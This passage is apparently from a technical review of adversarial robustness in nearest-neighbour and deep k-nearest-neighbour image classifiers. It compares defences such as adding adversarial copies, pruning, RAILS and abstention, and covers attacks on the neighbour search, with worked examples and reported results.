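With the adversarially trained features, adversarial accuracy rose as the hardening strength increased from 0 to 8, with little loss of standard accuracy. At a strength of 0, every copy is identical to its original, so both searches return the same neighbours and the method reduces to a DkNN. The improvement must therefore come from the perturbations rather than from counting twice as many votes. But the test images came from the same kind of attack on the same network as the copies, and the strength never exceeded the attacker's budget. These conditions favour the method, since an attacker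 could choose a different attack or budget.

The gain of 3.82 points is probably too large to be due to chance in the choice of test images. All the standard and adversarial accuracies they report are multiples of 0.02 percentage points, which suggests a test set of 5,000 images. For two accuracies near 50%, the standard error of the difference would then be about 1 point. However, they report only one figure for each combination, and a second training run could have produced a different gap. Even if the gain is real, adding the copies lowers standard accuracy by 1.46 points, so it raises overall accuracy only when more than about 28% of the inputs are attacked.

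The neighbour search itself seems to have contributed more than the copies did. The adversarially trained network scored 31.62% when it labelled the images itself, while a search for clean neighbours in the features of blocks 3 and 4 scored 46.66%. This comparison assumes that both figures come from the same network. The 15-point difference may reflect a real advantage of using neighbours, or PGD may have damaged the middle layers less because it targeted the network's output.

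### Independent evidence on the features

An earlier experiment supports the conclusion that the features matter most. In *Defending Against Adversarial Examples with K-Nearest Neighbor*, Sitawarin and Wagner (2019) stored only clean CIFAR-10 images and searched for the 75 nearest neighbours in the features of a 20-layer network. Unlike Wang and colleagues, they attacked the neighbour search directly, looking for a small perturbation that moves the input's features towards those of a nearby group of examples from another class. They report the average Euclidean length of successful perturbations, so a higher number means a more robust classifier.

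| | Standard accuracy with neighbours | Perturbation, network alone | Perturbation, with neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 93.0% | 0.21 | 0.14 |
| Adversarial training | 79.5% | 1.24 | 2.30 |

Switching from ordinary to adversarially trained features made the perturbation needed to fool the classifier sixteen times as large, with no adversarial examples in the reference set. The neighbour search helped only with the adversarially trained features and was slightly harmful with the ordinary ones. The switch also lowered standard accuracy by about 13.5 points, close to the 11.9 points Wang and colleagues lost when they made the same change, so DAEkNN's drop in standard accuracy also seems to come mainly from its features.

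These lengths can't be compared with accuracies measured at a fixed budget per pixel. The attack may also have missed shorter perturbations. On one adversarially trained MNIST network, Sitawarin and Wagner found that a different attack succeeded with much smaller changes. The difference on CIFAR-10 is large enough that some of it would probably remain under a better attack.

Sitawarin and Wagner also measured how much a network's third layer stretches small changes to MNIST digits in the most sensitive direction. The average stretch was 26.2 after ordinary training and 1.8 after adversarial training with Euclidean perturbations. The local intrinsic dimension of the features fell from 8.5 to 6.5. Both changes should make it harder for an attack to replace an input's nearest neighbours.

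But a low stretch alone isn't enough for robustness, since a network could achieve it by shrinking all distances, including those between classes. A variational autoencoder, a network that learns to compress and reconstruct images without using their labels, had a stretch of only 2.1, but the average perturbation needed to fool a neighbour search in its features was 2.09, almost the same as the 2.11 for the ordinary network. Sitawarin and Wagner describe these measures as far from an accurate guide to robustness.

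### When an added copy changes the label

An added example corrects an error only if it is closer to the attacked input than every example of a wrong class. Whether that happens depends on where the attack moves inputs from each class.

Suppose a one-neighbour classifier stores an example of class A at 0 on a line and one of class B at 10, so the border between the classes is at 5. An attack moves each example 2.5 towards the other class, and we add the attacked copies to the reference set at 2.5 (class A) and 7.5 (class B). The border is now halfway between the two copies, which is still 5. Before we added the copies, an attacked A input at 5.5 was 5.5 from the nearest A example and 4.5 from the nearest B example. These distances are now 3 and 2. Both have fallen by 2.5, so the classifier still labels the input B.

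A longer attack can make the copies useful, but it also causes errors on clean inputs. If each example moves by 6, the copy of A lands at 6 and the copy of B at 4. The attacked A input at 5.5 is now closest to the copy of A and gets the right label. But a clean A input at 3 is closest to the copy of B, so the classifier mislabels an input that it used to get right. On a line, the attacked points of one class have to pass through the other class's region, and a copy that helps the classifier label them correctly there also makes it mislabel nearby clean inputs.

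With a second dimension, the attack can send the two classes to different places. Put the A example at (0, 0) and the B example at (10, 0), so that the border is the vertical line x = 5. Suppose the attack moves the A example up and to the right, to (6, 4), and the B example down and to the left, to (4, −4). Then consider two attacked test inputs that land near these copies:

| Attacked input | Correct class | Distance to clean A | Distance to clean B | Distance to nearest copy |
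|---|---|---|---|---|
| (6, 3) | A | 6.7 | 5.0 | 1.0 (copy of A) |
| (4, −3) | B | 5.0 | 6.7 | 1.0 (copy of B) |

Clean examples alone would mislabel both inputs, but adding the copies corrects both labels. DAEkNN with K = 1 would give the same results. For the input at (6, 3), the copy of A would have a weight of 0.98 because it is closer than the clean B example by 4.

The copies work here because the attack moves test inputs in the same directions as it moved the stored examples. But they can make a new attack easier for someone who knows where the copies are. Before we added them, an attacker had to move an input from (0, 0) by at least 5 to change its label. Now the copy of B at (4, −4) is only 5.7 away, and the label changes halfway there, after a move of 2.8.

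The (b − a)/2 guarantee that Hagai and Weiss prove helps to explain this. Here a is the distance from the input to the nearest example of the right class, and b is the distance to the nearest example of a wrong class. Added copies can raise the guarantee by reducing a if they belong to the right class, or lower it by reducing b if they belong to a wrong one. When the input is identical to a stored clean example, a is already zero, so added copies can never raise the guarantee and may well lower it.

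Adding adversarial examples also means that the covering argument for clean data requires more closely spaced clean examples. If the classes are at least g apart, an attacked input is at least g − ε from every clean example of another class. An adversarial copy of one of those examples may be up to ε closer, so the minimum distance falls to g − 2ε. The argument needs a clean example of the right class closer than that, so every clean point must have a stored example of its own class within g − 3ε instead of g − 2ε. With classes 2 apart and ε = 0.5, the permitted distance falls from 1 to 0.5, and covering a two-dimensional sheet takes about four times as many examples.

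Copies of the right class could make up for the loss if one lay near every point an attack might reach. But that would require filling the whole band around the data, which in high dimensions takes far more examples than covering the data themselves. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell note that when clean data are dense, each example's cell extends far out from the surface of the data. A stray copy from another class can cut that cell short.

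### Added copies in raw input space

Experiments on ordinary nearest-neighbour classifiers, without a network, suggest that this danger is real. Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri compared a one-neighbour classifier with two versions that also stored attacked copies of the training examples. One version stored copies from the attack it would face, and the other stored copies from every attack in the experiment. The datasets were an artificial two-dimensional problem, the MNIST digits 1 and 7, and a task of telling older abalones (a kind of sea snail) from younger ones by physical measurements. Although they tuned the size of the perturbations for each version, a classifier that removed training examples mostly did better than either. They plotted accuracy against attack size but didn't give exact figures.

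Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2019), in *Robustness for Non-Parametric Classification*, report results for nine two-class datasets. All features ranged from 0 to 1, and they measured perturbation size as the largest change to any single feature. They attacked each training example once, added the attacked copies that were within 0.3 of the original to the training set, and then attacked the new classifier. For a one-neighbour classifier, their attack finds the smallest perturbation that changes the label, so the results don't depend on the attacker's luck or skill. For three neighbours, they used an approximate version of the attack.

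Each score below is the average perturbation needed to fool the classifier after adding the copies, divided by the average needed before. A score under 1 means the copies made the classifier easier to attack.

| Dataset | Perturbation before, one neighbour | Score, one neighbour | Score, three neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australian | 0.151 | 0.64 | 0.68 |
| Cancer | 0.137 | 0.82 | 1.06 |
| Covtype | 0.066 | 0.61 | 0.88 |
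| Diabetes | 0.035 | 0.83 | 0.87 |
| Fashion-MNIST, 0 and 6 | 0.029 | 0.90 | 0.88 |
| Fashion-MNIST, 3 and 5 | 0.075 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| Fourclass | 0.090 | 0.93 | 0.89 |
| Halfmoon | 0.058 | 1.05 | 0.93 |
| MNIST, 1 and 7 | 0.070 | 0.88 | 0.80 |

With one neighbour, adding the attacked copies to the reference set reduced robustness on eight of the nine datasets, by between 7% and 39%. With three neighbours, it also reduced robustness on eight. The same kind of training made decision trees more robust on six of the nine, so the drop for nearest neighbours doesn't mean the attacked copies were useless as training data.

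The way Yang and colleagues made their copies may explain the losses they measured. Their attack searches for the nearest point with a different label, so each copy should lie just across the border. In the example on the line, the copy of A would be just above 5 and the copy of B just below it. An attacker who starts at 0 now reaches the region labelled B after moving 2.5, halfway to the copy of B, instead of 5. The measured losses were smaller than this, as expected when the copies are spread over many dimensions.

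These results don't apply directly to DAEkNN, which searches network features, keeps the two sets separate and usually stores copies that use most of the PGD budget. DAEkNN's evaluation was also more favourable, because the PGD attack would have produced the same images with or without the stored copies, whereas Yang and colleagues' attacker responded to the enlarged reference set. A comparable test would search for the smallest perturbation that changes DAEkNN's own vote, with and without the copies, using the same adversarially trained features.

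## Do other changes to the reference set work better?

Removing stored examples has worked better than adding adversarial ones in small experiments on raw inputs, mainly because it eliminates those close to another class. The evidence for other changes is weaker. Adding low levels of random noise to the stored examples makes no difference. Generating new examples for each input helps somewhat but takes a lot of computing, and refusing to label distant inputs prevents some wrong answers but also loses some right ones.

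### Random noise

If attacked inputs cause errors because their distribution differs from that of the stored examples, the obvious remedy is to make the two distributions equal. Xing, Song and Cheng (2020), in *Predictive Power of Nearest Neighbors Algorithm under Random Perturbation*, analyse a case where a designer can do this exactly. The classifier receives a random point at distance ω from each test input x, instead of x itself. The designer removes the mismatch by adding the same kind of noise to every stored example.

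They measure performance by the regret, which is the error rate on noisy inputs minus the lowest possible error rate on clean ones. With n clean stored examples, d features and the best choice of k, the regret is of order

max(ω², n^(−4/(d+4))).

Noise below about n^(−2/(d+4)) therefore has little effect, and above that level the regret grows with ω². Xing and colleagues prove that, for large n, noisy stored examples do no better than clean ones at any ω up to about n^(−4/(3(d+4))). With 50,000 examples and five features, these two thresholds are about 0.09 and 0.20, ignoring constants. Between them, noise increases the regret and matching the distributions does not reduce it.

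A one-dimensional example suggests why. Suppose inputs are spread evenly along a line, with class A below 5 and class B above it, and noise moves each input by 1 in either direction. Half of the noisy inputs at 5.5 come from 4.5 (class A) and half from 6.5 (class B), so no reference set can help a classifier separate them. Noisy inputs at 3.5 all come from class A, and those at 6.5 all come from class B. The best border for noisy inputs can therefore stay at 5, the same border that clean examples give.

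In a simulation with five features and between 64 and 2,048 stored examples, the clean reference set did better for noise levels (ω) up to 0.5. At ω = 3 with 64 examples, the noisy set did better, with a regret of 11.6% compared with 13.8% for the clean set. On two real datasets, of abalones and possible pulsar signals, the error rates hardly differed when the noise was small.

Xing and colleagues also analyse an attacker who moves each input by up to ω in the direction that makes its more probable label less likely. The harm again grows with ω², but comparing their two formulas shows that with d features it is 2d times as large as with random noise, or ten times with five features. Their result shows that removing a mismatch between stored and test inputs need not improve a nearest-neighbour classifier at all, though they don't prove that noisy examples are useless against this attacker.

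### Breeding new examples for each input

RAILS, short for Robust Adversarial Immune-inspired Learning System, creates temporary examples for each input. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *RAILS*, modelled it on B-cells, the immune cells that multiply and mutate until some of them fit a new pathogen. Three of them also proposed DAEkNN. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2021) revised the method in a second version of *RAILS*, which has four steps:

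1. **Sensing.** Compare the network's prediction with the neighbours' labels, and pass on only the suspicious inputs. The main experiments skip this step.
2. **Flocking.** At each chosen layer, find the K nearest training images in every class separately.
3. **Affinity maturation.** Breed each class's images for several generations. A new image takes each pixel from one of two parents in the same class, may receive some random noise, and inherits the parents' label. Images with features closer to the input's are more likely to become parents.
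4. **Consensus.** Take the 5% of the final images whose features are closest to the input's, and output their most common label.

In an ordinary DkNN, an attacked image of a truck that lands among birds in feature space may have no trucks among its neighbours. RAILS starts with equal numbers of trucks and birds, alters both in pixel space, and compares the altered images with the input in feature space. A small pixel change moved the attacked truck near the birds, so a small change to a stored truck might move it there too.

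RAILS depends on the hypothesis that attacked images have shifted only slightly from their true class in the input space. This seems to contradict the argument for DAEkNN, which is that attacks increase the distance to the clean data. Both can be true if the shift is small in pixels but large in features, as suggested by the evidence that networks amplify small changes. In that case, the network causes much of the shift, and RAILS works around it by returning to pixels.

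One formula in the method looks odd because it favours the parent farther from the input, although the method aims to get closer to it. When two parents are at feature distances d₁ and d₂ from the input, the first supplies each pixel with probability d₁/(d₁ + d₂). With distances of 1 and 3, the closer parent would supply only a quarter of the pixels. The formula would make sense for a positive similarity score that grows as the distance shrinks, but Wang, Chen and colleagues define similarity as the negative distance, and the minus signs cancel.

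The comparison between RAILS and a DkNN used the same network for both, and PGD attacks with a budget of 60 on MNIST and 8 on the other datasets. SVHN contains photographs of house numbers, and CIFAR-100 is like CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes.

| | DkNN, standard | DkNN, adversarial | RAILS, standard | RAILS, adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 97.99% | 71.05% | 97.95% | 76.67% |
| SVHN | 93.18% | 35.7% | 90.62% | 48.26% |
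| CIFAR-10 | 86.63% | 41.69% | 82% | 52.01% |
| CIFAR-100 | 62.92% | 32.96% | 61.03% | 41.35% |

The CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 networks were adversarially trained, so even the DkNN has fair adversarial accuracy. On CIFAR-10, RAILS adds about 10 points of adversarial accuracy and loses 4.6 points of standard accuracy, which raises overall accuracy if more than about 31% of the inputs are attacked. Both accuracies are slightly higher than DAEkNN's 78.44% (standard) and 50.48% (adversarial), but the two methods used differently trained networks.

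The breeding step may account for only part of the gain. When Wang, Chen and colleagues switched it off in a test on 2,000 CIFAR-10 images with a single layer, adversarial accuracy fell from 59.2% to 55.65%. This 3.6-point drop is about a third of the gap between RAILS and the DkNN in the table.

On MNIST, the choice of layer mattered more than the new examples. At the same budget of 60, a plain neighbour search in raw pixels had an adversarial accuracy of 85.54%, and RAILS raised it to 88.83%. In the second convolutional layer, the plain search reached 69.18% and RAILS reached 73.42%. The plain pixel search used only clean digits, yet its adversarial accuracy was almost 9 points higher than that of the full RAILS in the table above, and its standard accuracy was only about 1 point lower.

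These attacks targeted the network, which gives an advantage to methods that search in pixels. On CIFAR-10, the network's accuracy was 32.57% under PGD and 30.26% under AutoAttack, a stronger attack. RAILS scored 52.84% against AutoAttack, slightly more than against PGD. An attack on its flocking step was more effective and lowered its accuracy to 45.5%.

RAILS can also enlarge the reference set permanently by saving bred images that are only moderately close to the input, which are meant to cover variants of the same attack. Wang, Chen and colleagues added 3,000 such images to the MNIST training set, an increase of 5%, and the DkNN's adversarial accuracy rose from 68.3% to 70.6% with no loss of standard accuracy. They tested this on 1,000 images, so the gain of 2.3 points could be partly luck. They did not test the risk that comes from letting people who submit inputs influence which examples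 the classifier keeps.

This defence takes a lot of computation because every bred image has to pass through the network. With 100 images per class, ten classes and ten generations, labelling one input would take 10,000 passes instead of one. Wang, Chen and colleagues suggest running the passes in parallel, replacing the random breeding with an approximation, or screening inputs more strictly in the first step. But strict screening depends on a detector, and an attacker who gets past the detector also avoids the rest of the defence.

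### Removing examples that are too close together

The opposite approach is to store fewer examples. A one-neighbour classifier is robust when examples with different labels are far apart and each test input has a stored example nearby. Most datasets contain close pairs with different labels, so Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri delete examples until any two with different labels are more than r apart. Their method, robust 1-NN, handles two classes and works as follows:

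1. Look up the k nearest neighbours of every stored example. If the share of one label is more than 1/2 + Δ, treat that label as the confident label at that point. Otherwise, the point has no confident label.
2. Mark an example as reliable if its own label matches the confident label there and every stored example within r has the same confident label.
3. Keep all the reliable examples, and as many of the others as possible without leaving two examples of different classes within r of each other.
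4. Label each new input by its single nearest neighbour among the examples that remain.

The number of neighbours in the first step is k = 3 ln(2n/δ)/Δ², where δ is the permitted chance of failure. Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri use Δ = 0.45 and δ = 0.1, so at least 95% of the neighbours have to agree. For 2,000 stored examples, k is about 157. For 50,000 it would be about 205, whereas their theorem for large k would require about 40,800. The lookup happens only once, before the classifier receives any inputs.

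A simpler method is to keep the largest well-separated subset without first marking the reliable examples. Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri decided against this because such a subset can be unstable even when n is large. Yang and colleagues use this method and call it adversarial pruning. With two classes, a standard matching algorithm finds the largest subset efficiently, but with three or more the problem is computationally hard in general.

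Pruning also has theoretical support. Zhang, Peng and Yang describe it as a finite-sample approximation to an optimally robust classifier. They also cite Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri's 2020 proof that pruning the data first lets nearest-neighbour and kernel classifiers approach the best possible robust accuracy as the dataset grows.

The guarantee for robust 1-NN follows from the (b − a)/2 condition. Suppose a test input is within τ of a reliable example of its own class. Every remaining example of the other class is more than r from that reliable example, and therefore more than r − τ from the input. So a is at most τ and b is more than r − τ, which means that no move shorter than (r − 2τ)/2 can change the label.

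Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri state the guarantee as r − 2τ, which appears to be too large by a factor of two. If the reference set holds only two examples, slightly more than r apart, the border lies halfway between them, so an input at either example has a robustness radius of about r/2. To guarantee a radius of r, the examples would have to be at least 2r apart.

### Why removing examples can beat adding them

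Suppose class A has stored examples at 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 on a line, and class B has them at 6, 7, 8, 9 and 10, plus a stray at 2.2. A test input of class A at 2 has a = 0 and b = 0.2, so its guarantee is only 0.1. If we require examples of different classes to be more than 1 apart, the stray conflicts with the A examples at 2 and 3. Deleting only the stray resolves both conflicts. The nearest B example is then at 6, so the guarantee rises to 2.

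Adversarial copies often lie closer to the other class than their originals do, so adding them to the reference set can shrink the gap between the classes. Removing examples widens the gap to any width the designer chooses, but it can also increase a, the distance to the nearest example of the right class.

A wider gap doesn't help by itself, however. In the example, deleting the A example at 4 and the B example at 6 would widen the gap from 2 to 4, but the border would still be at 5, so an input at 4.5 would be no safer. The benefit comes from removing stray examples and smoothing a ragged border, so it should be greatest where the classes overlap and labels are noisy.

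Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri's experiments fit this expectation. They compared robust 1-NN with an ordinary one-neighbour classifier and with the two versions that store adversarial copies. The reference sets held 2,000 artificial two-dimensional points forming two interlocking half-moons with a noisy region between them, 2,000 images of the MNIST digits 1 and 7, and seven measurements from each of 500 abalones. One attack moved each input straight towards the nearest stored example with a different label. Another used the gradients of a kernel classifier trained on the same examples.

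Robust 1-NN had the highest adversarial accuracy on the half-moon and abalone datasets at every attack size, under both attacks. On MNIST it was slightly less accurate than the others against small perturbations and more accurate against large ones. Attackers who didn't know the reference set had to train their own imitation of the classifier. They did less damage to all the classifiers, and the ranking was much the same.

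The advantage on MNIST is less useful than it looks. Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri report that when perturbations have a Euclidean length of 3, with pixel values between 0 and 1, the more effective attacks produce digits whose class is ambiguous even to people. It isn't clear that a classifier should keep the original label for such digits.

Removal also lowered standard accuracy on MNIST by at least 2 points, as estimated from the tests with imitations. Adding adversarial copies from a single attack lowered it little or not at all. A neural network that imitated robust 1-NN labelled 94.8% of the clean digits correctly and agreed with robust 1-NN on 98.7% of them. With two classes, robust 1-NN's accuracy must therefore have been between 93.5% and 96.1%. The same calculation, using kernel classifiers as the imitations, gives 98.2% to 99.6% both for the ordinary classifier and for the one with added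 copies.

Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri expect their method to work best with many examples relative to the number of dimensions. The MNIST reference set is already sparse, with 2,000 examples in 784 dimensions, and removal makes it sparser. But removal also did comparatively badly on Zhang, Peng and Yang's breast-cancer data, which has only three features.

A less drastic option keeps every example but corrects its label. Xing and colleagues analyse a classifier that relabels each stored example by a vote among its k nearest neighbours, then gives each new input the label of its single nearest example. It therefore takes the k-neighbour vote at the position of the nearest stored example instead of at the input. This is like adding noise to the input. The noise grows with the distance to that example, and this distance is of order n^(−1/d) for n stored examples with d features. Under their assumptions,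 the classifier's regret on clean inputs shrinks more slowly than that of an ordinary k-neighbour vote when there are more than four features.

In their experiments, the relabelled version made about 1.17 times as many errors as the ordinary vote on MNIST. On the pulsar data, its error rate was 2.21%, compared with 2.14% for the ordinary vote. They did not test relabelling against attacks, but it would remove the influence of strays without leaving holes in the reference set.

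Removing close pairs of examples from different classes is unlikely to fix a DkNN with an undefended network. Such a network already keeps most clean examples of different classes well apart in its late layers, so there would be few close pairs to remove. An attacked image of a truck that lands in the middle of the birds would still have only birds as neighbours.

### Refusing to answer

A nearest-neighbour rule can also decline to label an input that is too far from every stored example. Balcan, Blum and colleagues (2020) study this option in *On the Power of Abstention and Data-Driven Decision Making for Adversarial Robustness*. In their model, a small change to an image can move its features any distance, but only along a random direction. The attacker knows the classifier, the input and the direction, and chooses the distance.

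Against this attacker, any classifier that must always answer does badly on at least one class. The proof compares volumes:

1. Take a ball in feature space so large that almost all the data lie close to its centre, relative to its radius.
2. The classifier gives every point in the ball a label, so with two or more classes, some class fills at most half of the volume.
3. Start from an example of that class and pick a random point in the ball. About half the time or more, the point has a different label.
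4. The direction from the example to that point is random, so the attacker can change the label along at least about half of all directions.

With ten classes, some class fills at most a tenth of the ball, and by the same argument, the attacker can use about 90% of the directions. This holds for any shape of border and any distance between the classes. Bending the border to protect one class gives that class more of the space and so exposes another.

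The argument no longer holds if the classifier can leave most of the space unlabelled. Balcan and colleagues' classifier answers only when the nearest stored example is within a distance τ. An attacker who moves the features far away in a random direction usually leaves them farther than τ from every stored example, so the classifier refuses to answer. To cause a wrong answer, the attacker has to move the features to within τ of an example from another class.

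In many dimensions a random line rarely does this. In three dimensions, if a wrong-class example is ten times as far away as τ, about 1 direction in 400 leads close enough to it. With 512 features, the chance is below 1 in 10²³ even if the example is only slightly farther away than τ (τ equal to 0.9 of the distance). More generally, if the attacker can move freely in a random subspace of s dimensions, the chance of a wrong answer is at most about

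m · [cτ / (r√(1 − s/p))]^(p − s),

where m is the number of stored examples, p the number of features, r the distance from the input to the nearest wrong-class example, and c a constant. Balcan and colleagues also include a second term that shrinks exponentially with p − s. The bound is useful only if τ is much smaller than r and the attacker controls few of the dimensions.

A small τ also makes the classifier refuse more clean inputs. To keep refusals rare, almost all the clean data of each class must fit into a limited number of balls of radius τ/2, each dense enough to contain a stored example. This condition is similar to, but weaker than, the covering condition for clean data, and it also becomes hard to meet when the features have a high intrinsic dimension.

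Balcan and colleagues tested the rule on CIFAR-10 with 512 features from a ResNet-18. They trained the network by contrastive learning, which pulls the features of related images together and pushes those of other images apart. In the supervised version, related images are those with the same class label, and in the self-supervised version they are altered copies of the same image. In some tests they first deleted every stored example within τ of an example of another class. The attacker could move along one random line.

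| Features and rule | Clean inputs mislabelled | Clean inputs refused | Attacked inputs mislabelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised, linear classifier | 5.6% | none | 100% |
| Supervised, τ = 3 | 5.7% | 0.0% | 60.5% |
| Supervised, τ = 2 | 5.7% | 0.0% | 33.4% |
| Supervised, τ = 2, close examples deleted | 4.1% | 3.3% | 4.8% |
| Supervised, τ = 3, close examples deleted | 1.9% | 10.6% | 2.8% |
| Self-supervised, linear classifier | 8.9% | none | 100% |
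| Self-supervised, τ = 2 | 14.3% | 28.7% | 26.2% |
| Self-supervised, τ = 2, close examples deleted | 2.1% | 49.9% | 3.1% |

The best compromise for supervised features is τ = 2 with deletion. It labels 92.6% of clean inputs correctly, compared with 94.4% for the linear classifier, and gives far fewer wrong answers under attack. With self-supervised features, similar protection requires refusing half the clean inputs.

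With supervised features and τ = 2, deletion cut the share of mislabelled attacked inputs from 33.4% to 4.8%. The limit on distance is also essential. Balcan and colleagues report that a nearest-neighbour search has almost no robust accuracy without it. Letting a linear classifier refuse inputs close to its border would not help, because the attacker can move the features far enough past the border that the classifier gives a confident answer.

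The last column can't be compared with the adversarial accuracies of RAILS or DAEkNN, because Balcan and colleagues count a refusal as a success for the defence. A classifier that refused everything would score 0% in that column. This attacker can also force a refusal by moving the features far from all the stored examples, so the rule can stop an attacker from getting a wrong label but can't ensure that an attacked input gets the right one.

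Assuming a random direction also favours the defence. Balcan and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker who could move the features any distance in any direction would always win. Their analysis does allow for partly random directions. If the attacker's subspaces are at most κ times as concentrated as uniformly random ones, the bound on errors grows by a factor of order κ. But PGD chooses its perturbation to cause an error, and in Mao and colleagues' plots it moved attacked trucks into the centre of the clean birds. A truck there would have stored birds within τ, so the rule would label it a bird instead of refusing.

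## Do the reported gains survive attacks aimed at the neighbour search?

Most of the gains shrink, and some disappear. On MNIST, an earlier attack on the DkNN's neighbour search left its accuracy at 88.91%, but the attack in Sitawarin and Wagner's *On the Robustness of Deep K-Nearest Neighbors* (2019) lowered it to 17.44% with the same budget. On CIFAR-10, nearest-neighbour classifiers that use adversarially trained features seem to keep part of their advantage over the network itself. Wang and colleagues tested DAEkNN only with an attack on the network's output, so its adversarial accuracy of 50.48% is probably too high.

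### Why a vote gives an attacker no gradient

PGD computes how the loss would change if each pixel changed slightly. With a neighbour vote, the loss usually doesn't change, because a slight change to the input leaves the same neighbours in place. Suppose a classifier with k = 3 stores examples of class A at 1 and 2 on a line and examples of class B at 6 and 7. An input at 3 has the neighbours 2, 1 and 6, so A wins two votes to one. The neighbours stay the same as the input moves from 3 towards 4. Just past 4, the example at 7 replaces the one at 1, and B wins two votes to one.

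The share of votes for A is a step function, and its gradient at 3 is zero, so PGD has no direction to move in. This input would pass a robustness test that relied on PGD, although a move slightly larger than 1 changes its label.

The neighbour search has no gradient, so evaluators often attack the network's loss instead and then give the resulting images to the search. Ge and colleagues argue that tests which don't target the defence are weak evidence of its security. They appeal to Kerckhoffs's principle, a rule from cryptography that a system should stay secure even when the attacker knows how it works.

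Sitawarin and Wagner ran into a related problem with their own defence. One of their MNIST networks, adversarially trained with a limit on the change to each pixel, looked very robust when combined with a neighbour search. They suspected their gradient attack was failing to find good perturbations, so they tried a slower attack that uses only the classifier's output labels. On the first hundred test digits, the slower attack needed an average perturbation of about 2.0 in Euclidean length, much less than the gradient attack had needed.

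### The gains that Papernot and McDaniel reported

Papernot and McDaniel first tested the DkNN with three attacks on the underlying network. The basic iterative method (BIM) is closely related to PGD, and GTSRB is a collection of traffic signs in 43 classes. Each cell gives the accuracy of the network alone, then the accuracy of the DkNN. The budgets apply to FGSM and BIM.

| | FGSM | BIM | Carlini–Wagner |
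|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ε = 0.25 | 27.1%, 54.9% | 0.7%, 16.8% | 0.7%, 94.4% |
| SVHN, ε = 0.05 | 9.3%, 28.6% | 4.7%, 17.9% | 4.7%, 80.5% |
| GTSRB, ε = 0.1 | 12.3%, 22.3% | 6.5%, 13.6% | 3.0%, 74.5% |

The DkNN did better than the network in every case, but the largest gains came against the Carlini–Wagner attack, which looks for the smallest perturbation that fools the network. Papernot and McDaniel set the attack's confidence parameter to zero, so it could stop as soon as the network made an error. An image that has barely crossed the network's decision boundary may well still be classified correctly by another classifier. Ge and colleagues describe a different defence, a vote over many noisy copies of the input, that withstood this attack at low confidence but stopped working when the attacker raised the confidence slightly. The DkNN's 94.4% could also drop at a slightly higher confidence.

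Papernot and McDaniel put more weight on credibility, the DkNN's measure of how well the training data support its answer. Most attacked traffic signs had a credibility below 0.5. Under FGSM and BIM, the network's own confidence in its wrong answers was often above 0.9.

They also attacked the neighbour search. For each input, they picked as a guide the image from another class whose first-layer features were closest to the input's. They then altered the input to bring its first-layer features as close as possible to the guide's. The attack succeeded on 19.6% of MNIST inputs at ε = 0.3 and on 70.0% of SVHN inputs at ε = 0.1.

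Papernot and McDaniel nevertheless considered the DkNN robust to this attack, because the successful images looked ambiguous or showed a different digit. That judgement may be fair for MNIST, where Tramèr and colleagues also found that a budget of 0.3 can change the digit people see. But it doesn't show that the attack was strong. The attack tried to match a single guide image in a single layer, although an attacker needs only enough neighbours from the wrong class.

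### Smoothing the vote

Sitawarin and Wagner's attack of 2019 replaces the vote with a smooth approximation. In the real vote, a stored example counts if it is no farther away than the k-th neighbour. Call that distance η. The approximation lets an example's influence change gradually around η, using the sigmoid function σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−αt)). For an input z, the attacker looks for the perturbation δ within the budget that minimises

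Σᵢ wᵢ · σ(‖xᵢ − (z + δ)‖ − η),

where wᵢ is 1 for stored examples xᵢ of the wrong class and −1 for those of the right class. With α = 4, a wrong-class example contributes 0.88 when it is 0.5 outside the threshold and 0.12 when it is 0.5 inside. Bringing it closer lowers the sum gradually, so there is a gradient to follow. An example 3 outside the threshold contributes almost exactly 1 whichever way the input moves, so it has practically no influence, much as in the real vote. For the DkNN, the attack measures these distances in the features and adds up the results over all layers.

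Sitawarin and Wagner rebuilt the DkNN with Papernot and McDaniel's settings, including k = 75, and tested it on 9,250 MNIST digits. It labelled 98.83% of the clean digits correctly. They ran their own version of the guide-image attack for comparison. The last column gives the average credibility of the wrong answers.

| Attack and limit | Accuracy | Average length | Credibility |
|---|---|---|---|
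| Guide image, ε = 0.2 per pixel | 88.91% | 2.66 | 0.08 |
| Smoothed vote, ε = 0.2 per pixel | 17.44% | 3.48 | 0.10 |
| Guide image, length about 3.5 | 50.04% | 3.44 | 0.14 |
| Smoothed vote, length about 3.5 | 0.59% | 3.38 | 0.38 |

At ε = 0.3, the smoothed attack reduced accuracy to zero. Some of those digits may have changed their true class, but this explanation is less likely at ε = 0.2. Sitawarin and Wagner report that their perturbations with a per-pixel limit usually spread over the whole image without noticeably changing what it showed.

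One of their examples helps explain why searching several layers gave so little protection. They altered a 6 so that the DkNN classified it as a 5, and looked up its five nearest neighbours in each of the four layers. In the first layer, most neighbours were still 6s. In the last layer, almost all were 5s. The DkNN adds up the votes from all the layers, so if all 75 votes in the first layer were for the right class and all the votes in the other three were for one wrong class, the wrong class would win by 225 to 75. An attacker therefore doesn't need to bring the input close to the wrong class at every layer, although Papernot and McDaniel had argued that this would be necessary.

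The DkNN's credibility score held up better against the attack than its neighbours' vote did. If the DkNN rejected every input with a credibility below 0.1, its accuracy on clean digits would fall to 91.15%, and 28% of the adversarial examples would still pass at ε = 0.2 and 43% at ε = 0.3. Since the attack fooled about 83% of digits at ε = 0.2, roughly 23% of attacked digits would get a wrong label without being rejected. The attack wasn't designed to raise credibility, so one that was might get more examples past the threshold.

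### A stronger attack on more defences

The 2019 attack still overestimated robustness. It fixed the threshold η and its list of target examples at the start, and both became outdated as the input changed. In *Minimum-Norm Adversarial Examples on KNN and KNN-Based Models*, Sitawarin and Wagner (2020) recomputed both every 20 steps and started the search from several points, including nearby examples of other classes. They also replaced the sigmoid with a simpler function that becomes flat only once an example is on the desired side of the threshold.

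For a one-neighbour search in raw pixels, the exact attack of Yang and colleagues finds the smallest perturbation that changes the label, which gives a baseline for the approximate attacks. On a task of telling 3s from 5s, this perturbation had an average length of 2.48. The 2019 attack needed 3.43 (39% more) and the new one needed 2.75 (11% more). The exact attack took about 30 hours, while the new one took about 5 minutes. The exact attack can't handle a search in network features, because it relies on borders that are straight in the input space.

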